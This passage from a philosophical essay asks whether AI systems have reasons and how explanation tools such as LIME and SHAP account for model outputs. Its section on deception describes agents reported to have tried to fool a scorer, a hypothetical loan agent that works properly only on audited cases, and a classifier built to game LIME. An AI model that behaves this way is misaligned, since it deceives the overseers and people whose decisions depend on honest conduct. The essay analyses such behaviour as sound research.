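Zerilli's other example comes from LIME, a widely used post hoc tool. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a 0.9 chance of being a wolf. If the score stays near 0.9 when the tool hides the dog but falls to 0.2 when it hides the snow, the formula will give the snow a large weight. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier like this and found that it distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. Most wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them, and most huskies did not.

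Zerilli calls this a very pure case of intentional explanation. The classifier "believed" that snow indicates a wolf and that this picture had snow in it, so it "concluded" that the animal was a wolf. We can see that this is a bad reason, because snow is not a property of wolves. But the explanation cites two beliefs and a conclusion, and no desire. It also attributes a belief about snow, when the classifier may respond the same way to a white carpet. We would need to know whether it does to predict how it will classify pictures taken indoors.

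### Predicting an output and finding its reason

Zerilli agrees that an explanation must cite factors that were in fact operative. He thinks we can verify this through prediction, because operative factors are ones from which we could reliably predict the same outcome if events were replayed.

That test is too weak. Suppose the bank's model uses only missed payments, and 980 of 1,000 applicants either missed payments and live in a certain postcode, or neither missed payments nor live there. Someone who explains the decisions by postcode will correctly predict 98 per cent of them. They will also predict Ruth's refusal every time her case is rerun, although her postcode had nothing to do with it. The loan officer's grudge, which had no effect on the decision, would also have passed this test.

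Zerilli discusses a similar case in which a parole model never receives a prisoner's race but uses his age and criminal history, which correlate with it. Zerilli concedes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, since it would reveal a connection that exists partly because of discrimination. That seems right if we want to know whether the model is fair, but wrong if we want the reason for which this prisoner got his score.

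An investigator can do better without opening the network. She can look at the 20 applicants for whom postcode and missed payments don't go together, or change one item on Ruth's record at a time. LIME does something like this, and it can show that the record of missed payments made a difference, but not that a *belief* about them did. Knowing that the record mattered may be enough for Ruth, who mainly wants to know what to dispute. Sometimes a short answer isn't possible. Zerilli acknowledges that when fifty features contribute equally to a score, naming a few of them would lead to bad predictions, and naming them all would not be brief.

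He also argues that predicting a model's decisions isn't enough to explain them. A second copy of the bank's model would predict every decision perfectly and explain none of them. He says an explanation adds a compressed and meaningful form, which beliefs and desires can provide. However, he allows that explanations that don't mention agents may provide it too. "Two missed payments raised her score by 0.3" is as short as "The model believed that missed payments are a bad sign", and it supports at least as precise a prediction. If both explain the decision, the success of the second isn't evidence that the model had a reason.

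*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* makes a related defence of post hoc tools against the charge that they offer mere rationalisations. It argues that an explanation can give real understanding even when it comes from a separate system that works quite differently from the original. That may well be true, but people can also understand a great deal about a tide or an economy from an idealised model, and we don't suppose that tides have reasons, so understanding a system in this way doesn't show that it has reasons.

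Even a correct account of what influenced an output may leave us unable to judge it. In a medical example that Zerilli discusses, a system associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia. We know what the system "believes", but no statement of its beliefs includes the likely cause of the association, which is that doctors treat asthmatics more aggressively. It would therefore be a mistake to classify asthmatics as low-risk patients.

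### A desire with no rival

Zerilli concedes that the parole network's desires are trivial compared with its beliefs. A chess program pursues a win, and a thermostat set to 22 degrees brings the room back to that temperature when something disturbs it. The parole network only reproduces the kind of response it was trained on, and Zerilli grants that saying it wants to do this is close to saying that it wants to do what it does.

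Zerilli holds that desires help explain what people do. If you know only that a man believes certain traits go with reoffending, you can't tell what he will do. You also need to know that he sits on a parole board and wants to assess prisoners accurately. A corrupt officer with the same beliefs might release a dangerous friend. According to Zerilli, a network has no such ulterior motives, so we can always assume that its goal is to act on its beliefs.

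The officer's desire helps to explain his decision because he could have had the same beliefs and wanted something else. The classifier has no such alternative. If the bank began using the classifier's predictions to earn late fees, only the bank's aims would change. Zerilli may be right that we need to know what the classifier is for to predict its output, but we also need to know what a ruler is for to understand its marks, and a ruler has no desires. Davidson's desire condition requires a desire that belongs to the system itself, and the classifier doesn't seem to have one.

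### Opaque people and opaque machines

Zerilli also argues from parity that we should hold a machine doing a human's job to the same standards as the human, unless there is some special reason not to. We accept a parole officer's explanation in terms of beliefs and desires without asking about her neurons, so we should accept the same form of explanation from, or about, a machine.

Zerilli's argument relies on people and neural networks being hard to understand in the same way. The psychologist David Marr distinguished tasks that we can analyse systematically from phenomena that depend on many simultaneous processes whose interaction "is its own simplest description". Zerilli places both brains and deep networks in the second group. We could write down every step of a network's calculation and still not understand why it gave a particular answer. He therefore thinks that explanations of networks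 should predict at least as accurately as people's explanations of their own decisions, and he sees no reason to demand more.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2023) denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. Another difficulty is that we no longer have the same kind of access to both. Researchers can swap one state in a language model for another and rerun it, which nobody can do with a human officer. If parity is about what we can find out, we could reasonably ask more of the model than of the officer.

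Parity may also support a weaker conclusion than Zerilli wants. People accept an officer's brief explanation partly because they already assume that she has beliefs and desires that move her. O'Brien held that asking about someone's reasons presupposes this. People don't already assume it when they read the same brief explanation about a network. So parity shows, at best, that once we have grounds for thinking a network has reasons, we needn't trace them through its layers.

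### Too simple to deceive

People's stated reasons may not match what moved them. Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that machines would do worse, because supervised learning systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That assumption still looks safe for the networks he is discussing, which learn from labelled examples to make particular predictions. The bank's classifier, for example, returns a score without taking account of who will read it.

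(A misleading explanation doesn't require a deceptive *model*, though. The bank could build a classifier that recognises the odd, half-altered records on which a tool like LIME relies, and that treats those records fairly while it treats real applicants unfairly. The deception would be the bank's.)

The assumption does not extend to language-model agents. Anyone who thought the version of Claude that recommended chocolate for soup was giving its best cooking advice would have misread it. Researchers built that version to have the flaw, so it shows only that such aims are possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are stronger evidence because nobody set out to give them the aim of fooling the scorer, though METR had to infer that aim from what they did and wrote.

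This affects Zerilli's prediction test. Suppose the bank's agent handles 1,000 applications, and auditors check 900 of them. The agent assesses those 900 properly but approves the other 100 without reading them, and 70 of those 100 applicants happen to deserve approval. The explanation "It wants to assess risk accurately" then correctly predicts 970 of the 1,000 decisions, which is more accurate than most explanations of human conduct could be. But the agent wants to satisfy the auditors, and its decisions differ from the predicted ones only in 30 cases that nobody checks.

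Such an agent would be an even better subject for the intentional stance than the classifier, since we could explain its conduct only by attributing a nontrivial desire to it. Dennett's strategy therefore still works for deceptive models, but Zerilli's shortcut fails because we can no longer safely assume that the agent will simply act on its beliefs about risk. An explanation has to predict what the agent does when it has an opportunity to cheat.

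### Graff's two objections

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that post hoc explanations do not give a model's reasons. He is responding to Zerilli and a group led by Kevin Baum, who defend explaining outputs by reasons. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither applies to post hoc explanation tools or to the black-box models they explain.

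The first family explains an action by the agent's causal or dispositional states, as Davidson does. Graff objects that motivating reasons characteristically involve *normative attitudes*. The loan officer takes the applicant's two missed payments to count in favour of refusing, which is more than just moving from "she missed two payments" to "refuse". Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could be the basis of such an attitude. In the husky classifier, for example, snow in the picture raises the score for "wolf", and we can describe this completely without supposing that the classifier regards snow as *evidence* of anything.

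Graff calls the second family of theories interpretative. On these theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. *Reason explanation* (2004) similarly presents reason explanations as answers to why-questions. Graff draws two requirements from the interpretative view. Whoever gives a reason explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and it must make sense to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.

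For example, suppose a colleague tells Ruth that the officer refused her because of the missed payments. Ruth might ask why they matter now that she has paid the money back, why the officer didn't offer a smaller loan, or why two payments outweigh twenty years as a good customer. A colleague who knows the officer well could answer that the officer is anxious about losses this year and thinks people who miss payments once tend to do it again. If Ruth puts the same questions to a tool like LIME, it can at most return another set of weights. Someone at the bank could answer her questions, but would be giving the bank's reasons for using the model.

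This requirement applies to the person explaining, so a decision-maker's silence doesn't by itself rule out an explanation. Historians can give Caesar's reasons, for example, even though he has been dead for centuries. The classifier can't be explained this way because it has no outlook to describe accurately.

The objection seems weaker against some other systems, such as chess computers. A strong player can explain why a chess computer moved its knight by saying that the move threatens the queen, that losing the queen would ruin the opponent's position, and that the computer is trying to win. These answers can be right or wrong, and any player recognises winning as a concern. A defender of the intentional stance could say that Graff's requirements come in degrees and that a chess computer meets them within the small area of chess. Graff could reply that the player is describing what makes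 the move good, and that nothing shows the move appealed to the computer for those reasons.

Graff concludes that other conceptions, such as causal explanation, suit the outputs of these tools better. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, proposes instead that the field could improve post hoc methods by moving from causal explanation to explanation by reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also defend appeals to a system's own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems are useful. Reaching their conclusion from this premise takes substantial further argument, since pocket calculators are useful too. They may think that a system that gets difficult decisions right must be responding to whatever makes them right. Graff could accept this and still ask whether the system treats those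 things as reasons.

### Does acting for a reason require treating it as one?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who responds for a reason must treat it as counting in favour of the response. Those who think so can point to cases where a reason triggers a response but isn't the ground for it. If Ruth blushes because the officer insults her, her belief about the insult explains the blush, but she doesn't blush in light of it. A natural suggestion is that she doesn't treat the insult as counting in favour of blushing. Paul Boghossian makes a parallel demand about reasoning, which he calls the *taking condition*: a person who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it, and draw it because she does.

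The strongest version of the requirement may lead to a regress. Suppose the officer can act on the missed payments only if she also believes that they are a reason to refuse. If that belief must also guide her as a reason, she seems to need a third belief, that the second also counts in favour of refusing, and so on. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895, in a dialogue where a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but always asks for one more before drawing the conclusion. At some point a person must respond to a consideration without a further belief that it is a reason.

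The strong version also excludes too many agents. A two-year-old can reach for a cup because there is juice in it without having the concept of a reason. Nomy Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. She argues that Huck acts for good moral reasons, although he would deny that they are reasons.

A weaker version avoids both problems. To treat the missed payments as a reason, the officer need only be disposed to count them in favour of refusing, weigh them against other things, and stop relying on them if she learns that the bank's computer lost the payments. She needs no further belief, so the regress doesn't start, and Huck and the two-year-old can also treat things as reasons.

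The strength of Graff's first objection depends on which version is right. If treating something as a reason requires a belief about reasons, neither the bank's classifier nor the wolf detector comes close. If dispositions are enough, his question has at least the outline of an answer, because a trained network has dispositions. Even then, the classifier probably doesn't treat missed payments as a reason. They raise its score, but it has no input through which anyone could tell it that the payments were not really missed. Likewise, nobody can tell the wolf detector that the photograph comes from a sled race. A language-model agent can read a note containing such a correction, and the engineers can check whether the missed payments then lose their influence.

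Graff might answer that even these dispositions leave out something normative, the officer's ability to recognise that she has made a mistake. If she discovers that she has been refusing people because of their postcodes, she changes her habits and also thinks that she should have decided differently. Requiring this seems fair, though perhaps too strict for the two-year-old. One could test part of it in an AI system by showing the system its past decisions, some of them inconsistent with the considerations it relies on, and seeing whether it corrects only those without being asked.

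### When the model can answer back

Graff objected to explanation tools for black-box models partly because they can't answer Ruth's further questions, but a language model can. If Ruth asks the bank's agent why two missed payments outweigh twenty years as a customer, it will give her a reasonable-sounding answer, and it will also answer her next question.

But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and fluency is poor evidence of accuracy here. A model trained on human writing can explain the decisions of almost any loan officer, real or fictional. The bank could test this by showing its agent a refusal that the old classifier produced, telling the agent that the decision was its own, and asking for the reasons. If the agent defended that refusal as readily as its own decisions, we would learn from its answers how one could justify refusing Ruth, but little about why the agent refused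 her.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, suggests a different standard, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, on which giving a reason means taking on commitments. If a speaker's claim conflicts with something else she says, she can lose her entitlement to the claim and has to repair or withdraw it. Muhammad applies this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is taking part in this practice or only producing "reason-shaped prose".

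The standard is useful because it connects answers with conduct. If the agent tells Ruth that anyone who missed two payments would get the same decision, it should also refuse her brother if he has missed two. If it doesn't, it should change either its account or its decision. An agent that did this across many cases would provide much more than a set of weights can. But a commitment normally lasts, and the same model may talk to Ruth's brother an hour later with no record of what it told her. In that case, it isn't clear who is bound by the earlier answer. An agent that keeps its policies in a file is in a better position, provided it actually follows them.

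The requirement of recognisable concerns is harder to assess. Language models express concerns that anyone would recognise, and agents pursue goals over many steps. But when a model's choice between two patients depends on which description comes first, we can't accurately say why it cared more about one of them. So Graff's second objection applies to some language model outputs but not others. The objection is much weaker when an agent's answers match what it does in new cases and its aims remain stable when the wording changes.

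Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, makes a broader argument that would apply to language models however well they answered. Drawing on Wittgenstein, it concludes that AI systems, now and in the foreseeable future, do not have *moral* reasons because they do not share our "form of life". According to the summary in Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community in which they learn from one another and hold one another responsible, and AI systems are not fully part of that community.

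Language models learn from what people write, and people correct them in training, but the models hardly take part in holding anyone responsible. An agent that refuses Ruth unfairly will not have to face her afterwards. Even if the argument is right about moral reasons, it doesn't obviously extend to every motivating reason. An agent that tries a second credit bureau because the first one's website is down may be acting for a reason, and it doesn't seem to need to belong to a moral community to do that.

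### How people explain a car that stops

Graff warns that explaining models in terms of reasons may create false expectations and possibly lead users to rely on the models too much. Experiments with users can help show whether it does.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain driving. They made 14 short traffic animations, each showing a blue car doing something that might need explaining. In one, the car turned right at a corner where a building blocked the view, and stopped for pedestrians at a crossing. Each of the 54 participants watched seven animations and was asked to describe in writing what the car did, explain why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently.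 The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving and the others only that it was a car.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, not including the plain descriptions. Each person read 13 explanations of one scene and rated how much each concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whether it was satisfying and complete, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car.

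Participants referred to mental states as often for a self-driving car as for a human driver. Explanations written in answer to the question about goals got better ratings than those about how the scene could have been different. The more an explanation seemed to concern purposes, the better and more trustworthy people thought it was, and this predicted both judgments better than anything else the researchers measured.

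These results support Dennett's claim that the intentional stance comes naturally, even with machines. They are weaker evidence that people prefer purposes to causes. Gyevnar and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations citing either purposes or influences to those citing hypothetical changes. For the car at the crossing, an explanation that it acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that cited the influence of the pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. The people who wrote the explanations also knew where the car was going, but the raters did not, so explanations that mentioned the goal may have done well partly because they supplied a missing fact.

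Earlier studies reviewed by Gyevnar and colleagues had favoured explanations that describe a hypothetical change. In one by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, a simple program judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied to hear that the person would have been under the limit after three units than that five units had put him over it. Studies of this kind also found that such explanations made people better at predicting the system. This is a problem for anyone who defends belief-desire explanations on the grounds that they help people predict, because the explanations that helped here cited neither beliefs nor desires. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car is complex enough for people to see it as an agent, and that this changes which explanations they want. Their own experiment measured which explanations people liked, but not whether those explanations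 helped them predict what the car would do next.

It also gives some support to Graff's worry. The blue car was an animation, with no driver or driving software whose aims an explanation could get right. People still found explanations that cited the car's purposes satisfying, and thought these explanations helped them judge when to trust it. Adults under time pressure sometimes accept purposes as explanations even of inanimate processes. So when people find a reason explanation of a machine convincing, that is very little evidence that the machine had the reason.

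The study doesn't show that anyone relied on a car too much, since nobody had to rely on one. To test that, researchers would have to give people different explanations of a real system and see what they expected it to do in cases where it fails. Someone told that a car stopped to keep the pedestrians safe will probably expect it to stop for a man in dark clothes who crosses where there are no markings, while someone told that it brakes when it detects people on a marked crossing will be more careful. If the car's software responds only to marked crossings, people would like the first explanation better, but relying on it could get somebody killed.

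## Explaining outputs by what counts in their favour

Some reason explanations mention no purpose. If a model refuses Ruth a loan and she asks why, the bank can cite the size of her debts. This is a normative reason because it counts in favour of refusing her, even if the model has no desires.

This kind of explanation seems to avoid most of the difficulties about beliefs and desires, because it concerns Ruth's debts rather than the inside of a network. But a consideration can support an output that came about in some other way. If a faulty data feed caused the refusal, Ruth's debts still support it but don't explain it. Some respond that the system must also have *relied* on the consideration, in a sense that doesn't require a belief or a desire. Others stop trying to explain the output and say that Ruth is owed a justification instead.

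### A hiring system and the person who must decide

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin with an example about blame. Herbert, who hires managers for a company, rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. April can rightly blame Herbert, but if a fully automated system ranks her last because of her race and gender, there may be nobody she can blame, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

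Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care. They also think justice requires it. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April is entitled to have somebody admit the wrong and make amends, because many people helped build and use the system that caused the harm.

It is hard to hold any of those people responsible for one particular ranking. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen how the system would treat an unusual application, and it may be the least biased system that anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. (They allow exceptions, such as self-driving cars, where a person may not have time to take over.)

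Giving Herbert the final decision isn't enough to make him responsible for discrimination, because a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description. The man in Davidson's example who flips a light switch doesn't know that he is alerting a prowler. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system that a trustworthy body has approved, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could help him even if the system never receives her race. If it showed that her university, hobbies and postcode weighed heavily, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system ranked similar candidates.

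In Baum and colleagues' main case, Herbert has read the job applications himself and put April in his top three because of her experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language. The AI system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. They conclude that without explanations, the system's recommendation is pointless when it agrees with him and undermines his responsibility when it doesn't.

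This seems too strong. Agreement can be useful, as when a second medical opinion confirms the first. And if the system has been right in 80 per cent of its past disagreements with Herbert, he has a good reason to defer to it. But he couldn't tell from that record whether he was wronging April, because the system's mistakes might fall mainly on Black applicants. So an unexplained recommendation can be worth following even if Herbert has no way to know that he is discriminating.

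People also handle such disagreements badly in practice. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent of the time when they could see the verdicts of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those helped by a system with 75 per cent accuracy.

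A real Herbert might therefore defer too little or too much. Reason explanations would not necessarily correct this, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually fall short. In his view, people need to be able to explain the *final decision*. He would give AI systems supporting roles in which Herbert could explain his choice without mentioning any opaque output.

### The roles a consideration can play

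Baum and colleagues explain a recommendation by reasons, using what they call a functional picture of motivating reasons. In this picture, a system's motivating reason is information, true or false, that plays a certain role in determining its output. The system need not be aware of the information or want anything. This resembles Dancy's view that people act on considerations rather than states of mind, but Dancy was writing about agents.

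On the functional picture, the model that received Ruth's income as zero refused her for the false reason that she had no income, just as the misinformed officer did. This clearly answers a question that the causal account makes difficult, but the functional picture may attribute reasons to too many things. A smoke alarm also responds to information, and few people would say that it sounds for the reason that there is a fire.

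Baum and colleagues can reply that reasons have more varied roles in a decision than smoke has in an alarm. A consideration can count for or against an output, with more or less weight. It can also strengthen or weaken another consideration, or *disable* it so that it no longer counts. In their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as disabling her Yale education as a reason to hire her. It also counts the bribe as a reason against hiring her, because bribery suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has low standards, agrees that Yale no longer counts but thinks the bribe favours April, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

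If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe stopped Yale from counting in her favour or only counted against her. Suppose that in one system Yale is worth 2 points, and the bribe cancels those points and subtracts 1 more, so April scores −1. In another, Yale keeps its 2 points and the bribe subtracts 3, so she also scores −1. Without the bribe, she would score 2 in both. Changing a different fact distinguishes the systems. With the bribe still in place, if April had turned down her place at Yale and studied elsewhere, she would score −1 in the first system and −3 in the second.

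With a full account of these roles, Herbert could find out whether his disagreement with the recommendation is about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what that fact supports. He could then correct his own view or reject the recommendation.

Baum and colleagues recognise that a neural network may not supply such an account. It may have no decision process of the right kind, its reasons may be spread across many units where nobody can find them, or they may be too complicated for people to grasp. The researchers suggest approximating, as people do when they explain one another. They would build a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants, as LIME does, but design it so that people can properly attribute reasons to it.

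This proposal is hard to reconcile with their requirement that an explanation refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation "and not to confabulations", because a simpler system can match a network's recommendations while relying on different information. Graff objects more generally that nothing in a black-box model amounts to treating a consideration as favouring an output. However, attributing a role to a consideration makes a testable claim about the original network, as the example of April's score shows. If the simpler system includes a disabler and predicts −1 for the applicant who turned Yale down, but the network gives her −3, the explanation is wrong. So the functional picture gives reason explanations some content that people can check without looking for desires, but it makes "acting for a reason" a much less demanding notion than Davidson's.

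### Justifying an output without explaining it

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2024) challenged the growing consensus that AI systems must be explainable, arguing that explainability often fails to meet the conditions that would make it a moral or legal requirement. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that an explanation has to give motivating reasons, which post hoc explanation tools are supposed to supply but can't. They argue that a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply.

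They object that LIME explains one person's result with a straight-line approximation to a complicated boundary. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the weights that fit one applicant's refusal may not fit another's. They regard such an explanation as a rationalisation.

They extend the complaint to SHAP, another widely used tool, which uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. They illustrate the method with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob books first, the fare is $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50. Alice doesn't add $7.50 in either order, though this may be a fair way to split the $20. Likewise, the share of Ruth's score that SHAP assigns to her missed payments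 need not match any step in the model's calculation.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining and justifying an action with the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His desire to find out whether he is infected and his belief that donating will let him do so explain his action in the way Davidson describes. But they don't justify it, because John could have gone to his doctor without risking other people's health.

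A justification also doesn't require an explanation. They point out that an appeal judge reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police. People trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. An explanation doesn't guarantee trust either. Nobody would trust a perfectly transparent system for allocating kidneys if it marked patients down for driving a red sports car.

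Babic and colleagues also use a queue for kidneys as their main example. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, take the first 50 places. Fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, take the rest, and one of them, Tom, is in position 57. Tom is owed a moral argument for the ordering, which might appeal to need, the chance of a successful transplant, or years of healthy life gained. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this queue, though they consider a lottery, which might be fair despite its result. A justification may therefore defend the procedure, the outcomes or both. They doubt that a machine should write the justification, because data about people's preferences can't settle which moral principle is right.

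This proposal suits a question like Tom's, but it has trouble with a decision that happened to be right. Suppose the bank's model refuses Ruth because of her postcode, and her debts would have justified refusing her anyway. The bank can justify refusing Ruth, but it can't justify refusing her neighbour, who has no debts and whom the model also refuses. Babic and colleagues could say that the bank must justify the *process*, which treats postcodes as grounds for refusal. That seems right, but someone has to find out what the model relies on to know that the process does this. They accept something similar about judges, since they say in a note that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal.

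Their argument is also narrower than its conclusion. The complaints about LIME and SHAP concern simplified stand-ins for a model, so they don't apply to experiments on the model itself, such as the one in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California. Babic and colleagues add that machines don't in general have readily discernible motivations, but this is a claim about machines rather than about the tools used to explain them. If it is true because machines have no motivations at all, the tools haven't missed any.

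Part of the dispute with Baum and colleagues is verbal. Babic and colleagues tie motivating reasons to an agent's mental states, whereas Baum and colleagues treat them only as information with the right role. But the two groups also disagree about what people need. Herbert can't resolve his disagreement with the system by writing a justification for one of the two choices, because he could write a decent one for either. The system may have picked up on something he doesn't know, that people with April's strengths soon leave. If this is true, it is a normative reason against hiring her. He needs to know what the system relied on to find out what counts against her.

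### Whether the law requires motives

Public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog lists European names for this duty: *begrundelse* in Danish, *Begründung* in German and *motivation* in French. The duty is to state the legal basis of the decision, although the French word suggests motives. Lawyers disagree about whether a system without motives could fulfil the duty.

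Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving adequate reasons is part of respecting people as agents, and that algorithms whose predictions nobody can independently verify compromise this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has used such an algorithm to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that the benefits of these algorithms may sometimes outweigh this drawback.

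One defence of these algorithms, similar to Zerilli's argument from parity, is that human brains are black boxes too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that nobody has ever justified an official decision by describing the official's brain. In their view, administrative law is concerned with the official's motivating reasons. We can ask officials for these reasons and examine their answers, so people are not black boxes in that respect.

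Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that the law requires justifying reasons, not brain chemistry, but deny that such reasons must come from anyone's motives. An official's motive may have nothing to do with what legally justifies the decision. They argue that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that these reasons belong to the institution, with an official reconstructing them when someone challenges the decision. On this view, a system with no motives could meet the requirement as well as a person. An earlier paper by Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, *What's in the Box?*, proposes an "administrative Turing test" for checking AI-supported decisions against the standard the law already applies to people.

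Slosser and Olsen are right that a good legal reason doesn't become worse because its author had no motive. But some legal tests concern what a decision-maker relied on. As Sarid and Ben-Zvi explain, an American court can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary or capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. A good reason found afterwards doesn't show that the agency passed this test.

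Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm selects claims for investigation by the claimant's nationality. Staff then search each selected file for an irregularity and cite it in a letter. Most files contain some irregularity, so staff may be able to give a sound reason in every letter, and a judge who reads only one letter will find nothing wrong. She will see the pattern if she compares the claimants who received letters with others who had the same irregularities but received none. Someone applying a standard limited to justifying reasons can therefore expose a hidden ground for decisions, but only by examining many cases and asking why the stated reason wasn't applied consistently. Slosser and Olsen say that institutions must be robust enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations. The claimant depends heavily on this safeguard because she usually sees only her own letter.

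### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat the neurons of a network as reasons, whereas the reasons discussed so far have been facts about applicants, patients and claimants. They focus on *epistemic* reasons, which support believing something. Dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain, and a weather forecast may be another. Such reasons have strengths and can oppose one another, and a rational person takes all of them into account before forming a belief. Hornischer and Leitgeb compare them to forces, which physicists represent as vectors and add.

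To apply this idea, a researcher chooses a set of situations, or "worlds", in which the network could be used. For the bank's model, these could be a thousand past applicants. She then runs the network on each one and records a neuron's activations in order. That list is the neuron's *reasons vector*. A proposition is a set of worlds, so "The applicant will default" is the set of applicants who did default.

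The researcher also needs a prior b, which gives each world a probability before she considers the neuron. The vector x changes the probability of a proposition A from b(A) to

b∗x(A) = (sum of e^xₖ × b(wₖ) over the worlds wₖ in A) / (sum of e^xₖ × b(wₖ) over all worlds)

Here xₖ is the neuron's activation in world wₖ, and e is about 2.72. Worlds in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" A is half the natural logarithm of the posterior odds divided by the prior odds:

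strength = ½ log( [b∗x(A) / b∗x(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] )

A positive strength means that the neuron supports A, and a negative strength means that it counts against A.

Suppose there are four equally likely applicants, and the first two default. The prior odds of default are 1, because half of the applicants default. If a neuron has the vector (1, 1, −1, −1), the two defaulters contribute e + e, about 5.44, and the others contribute 1/e + 1/e, about 0.74. The posterior odds are 5.44/0.74, or about 7.39, and half the logarithm of this is 1. So the neuron supports default with strength 1 and raises the probability of default from 0.5 to 0.88.

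Another neuron has the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), so it is active only for the first defaulter. Since e² is about 7.39, the defaulters now contribute 7.39 + 1 = 8.39 and the others 1 + 1 = 2. The odds are 4.19, and the strength is about 0.72.

Researchers interpret a group of neurons by adding their vectors. If a third neuron has the vector (0, 2, 0, 0), it also supports default with strength 0.72. The second and third neurons together have the vector (2, 2, 0, 0), which supports default with strength 1 rather than the sum of their strengths, 1.44. Hornischer and Leitgeb point out that these strengths don't generally add up, even though the vectors do. They can therefore describe distributed representations, since a neuron can support many propositions to different degrees and a group can support a proposition more strongly than any of its members.

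### Digits and film reviews

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a classic network design for recognising handwritten digits. Their version was over 99 per cent accurate. They used 1,024 labelled images as worlds, gave each the same prior probability, and calculated how strongly every neuron supported propositions such as "The image shows a 3".

Strengths were small for neurons in early layers and larger for those in later layers. Each of the ten output neurons strongly supported its own digit and counted against the others, as expected in such an accurate network. In an example Hornischer and Leitgeb give, a neuron supports "3" with strength 2.36. If one image in ten shows a 3, this neuron raises the probability of a 3 from 10 to about 93 per cent. When they trained the network three times from different random starts, different neurons in the middle of the network supported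 "3", but the output neurons behaved alike. The method can therefore describe something the three networks have in common even though their individual weights differ. Ramsey and colleagues had thought such a common feature would be hard to find.

A high strength shows only that a neuron's activity goes with a digit, so Hornischer and Leitgeb also changed activations, in a variant of activation patching. They worked on a layer of 128 neurons. In one experiment, they gave the network an image of some digit, found the 20 neurons that counted most strongly *against* that digit, and set each neuron's activation a to

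a′ = m − 3a

where m is the neuron's average. A neuron with an average of 0.5 and a current activation of −2 would go to 6.5, so the change makes the neuron oppose the digit forcefully instead of giving way. The network then named a different digit every time for nine of the ten digits, the exception being 1.

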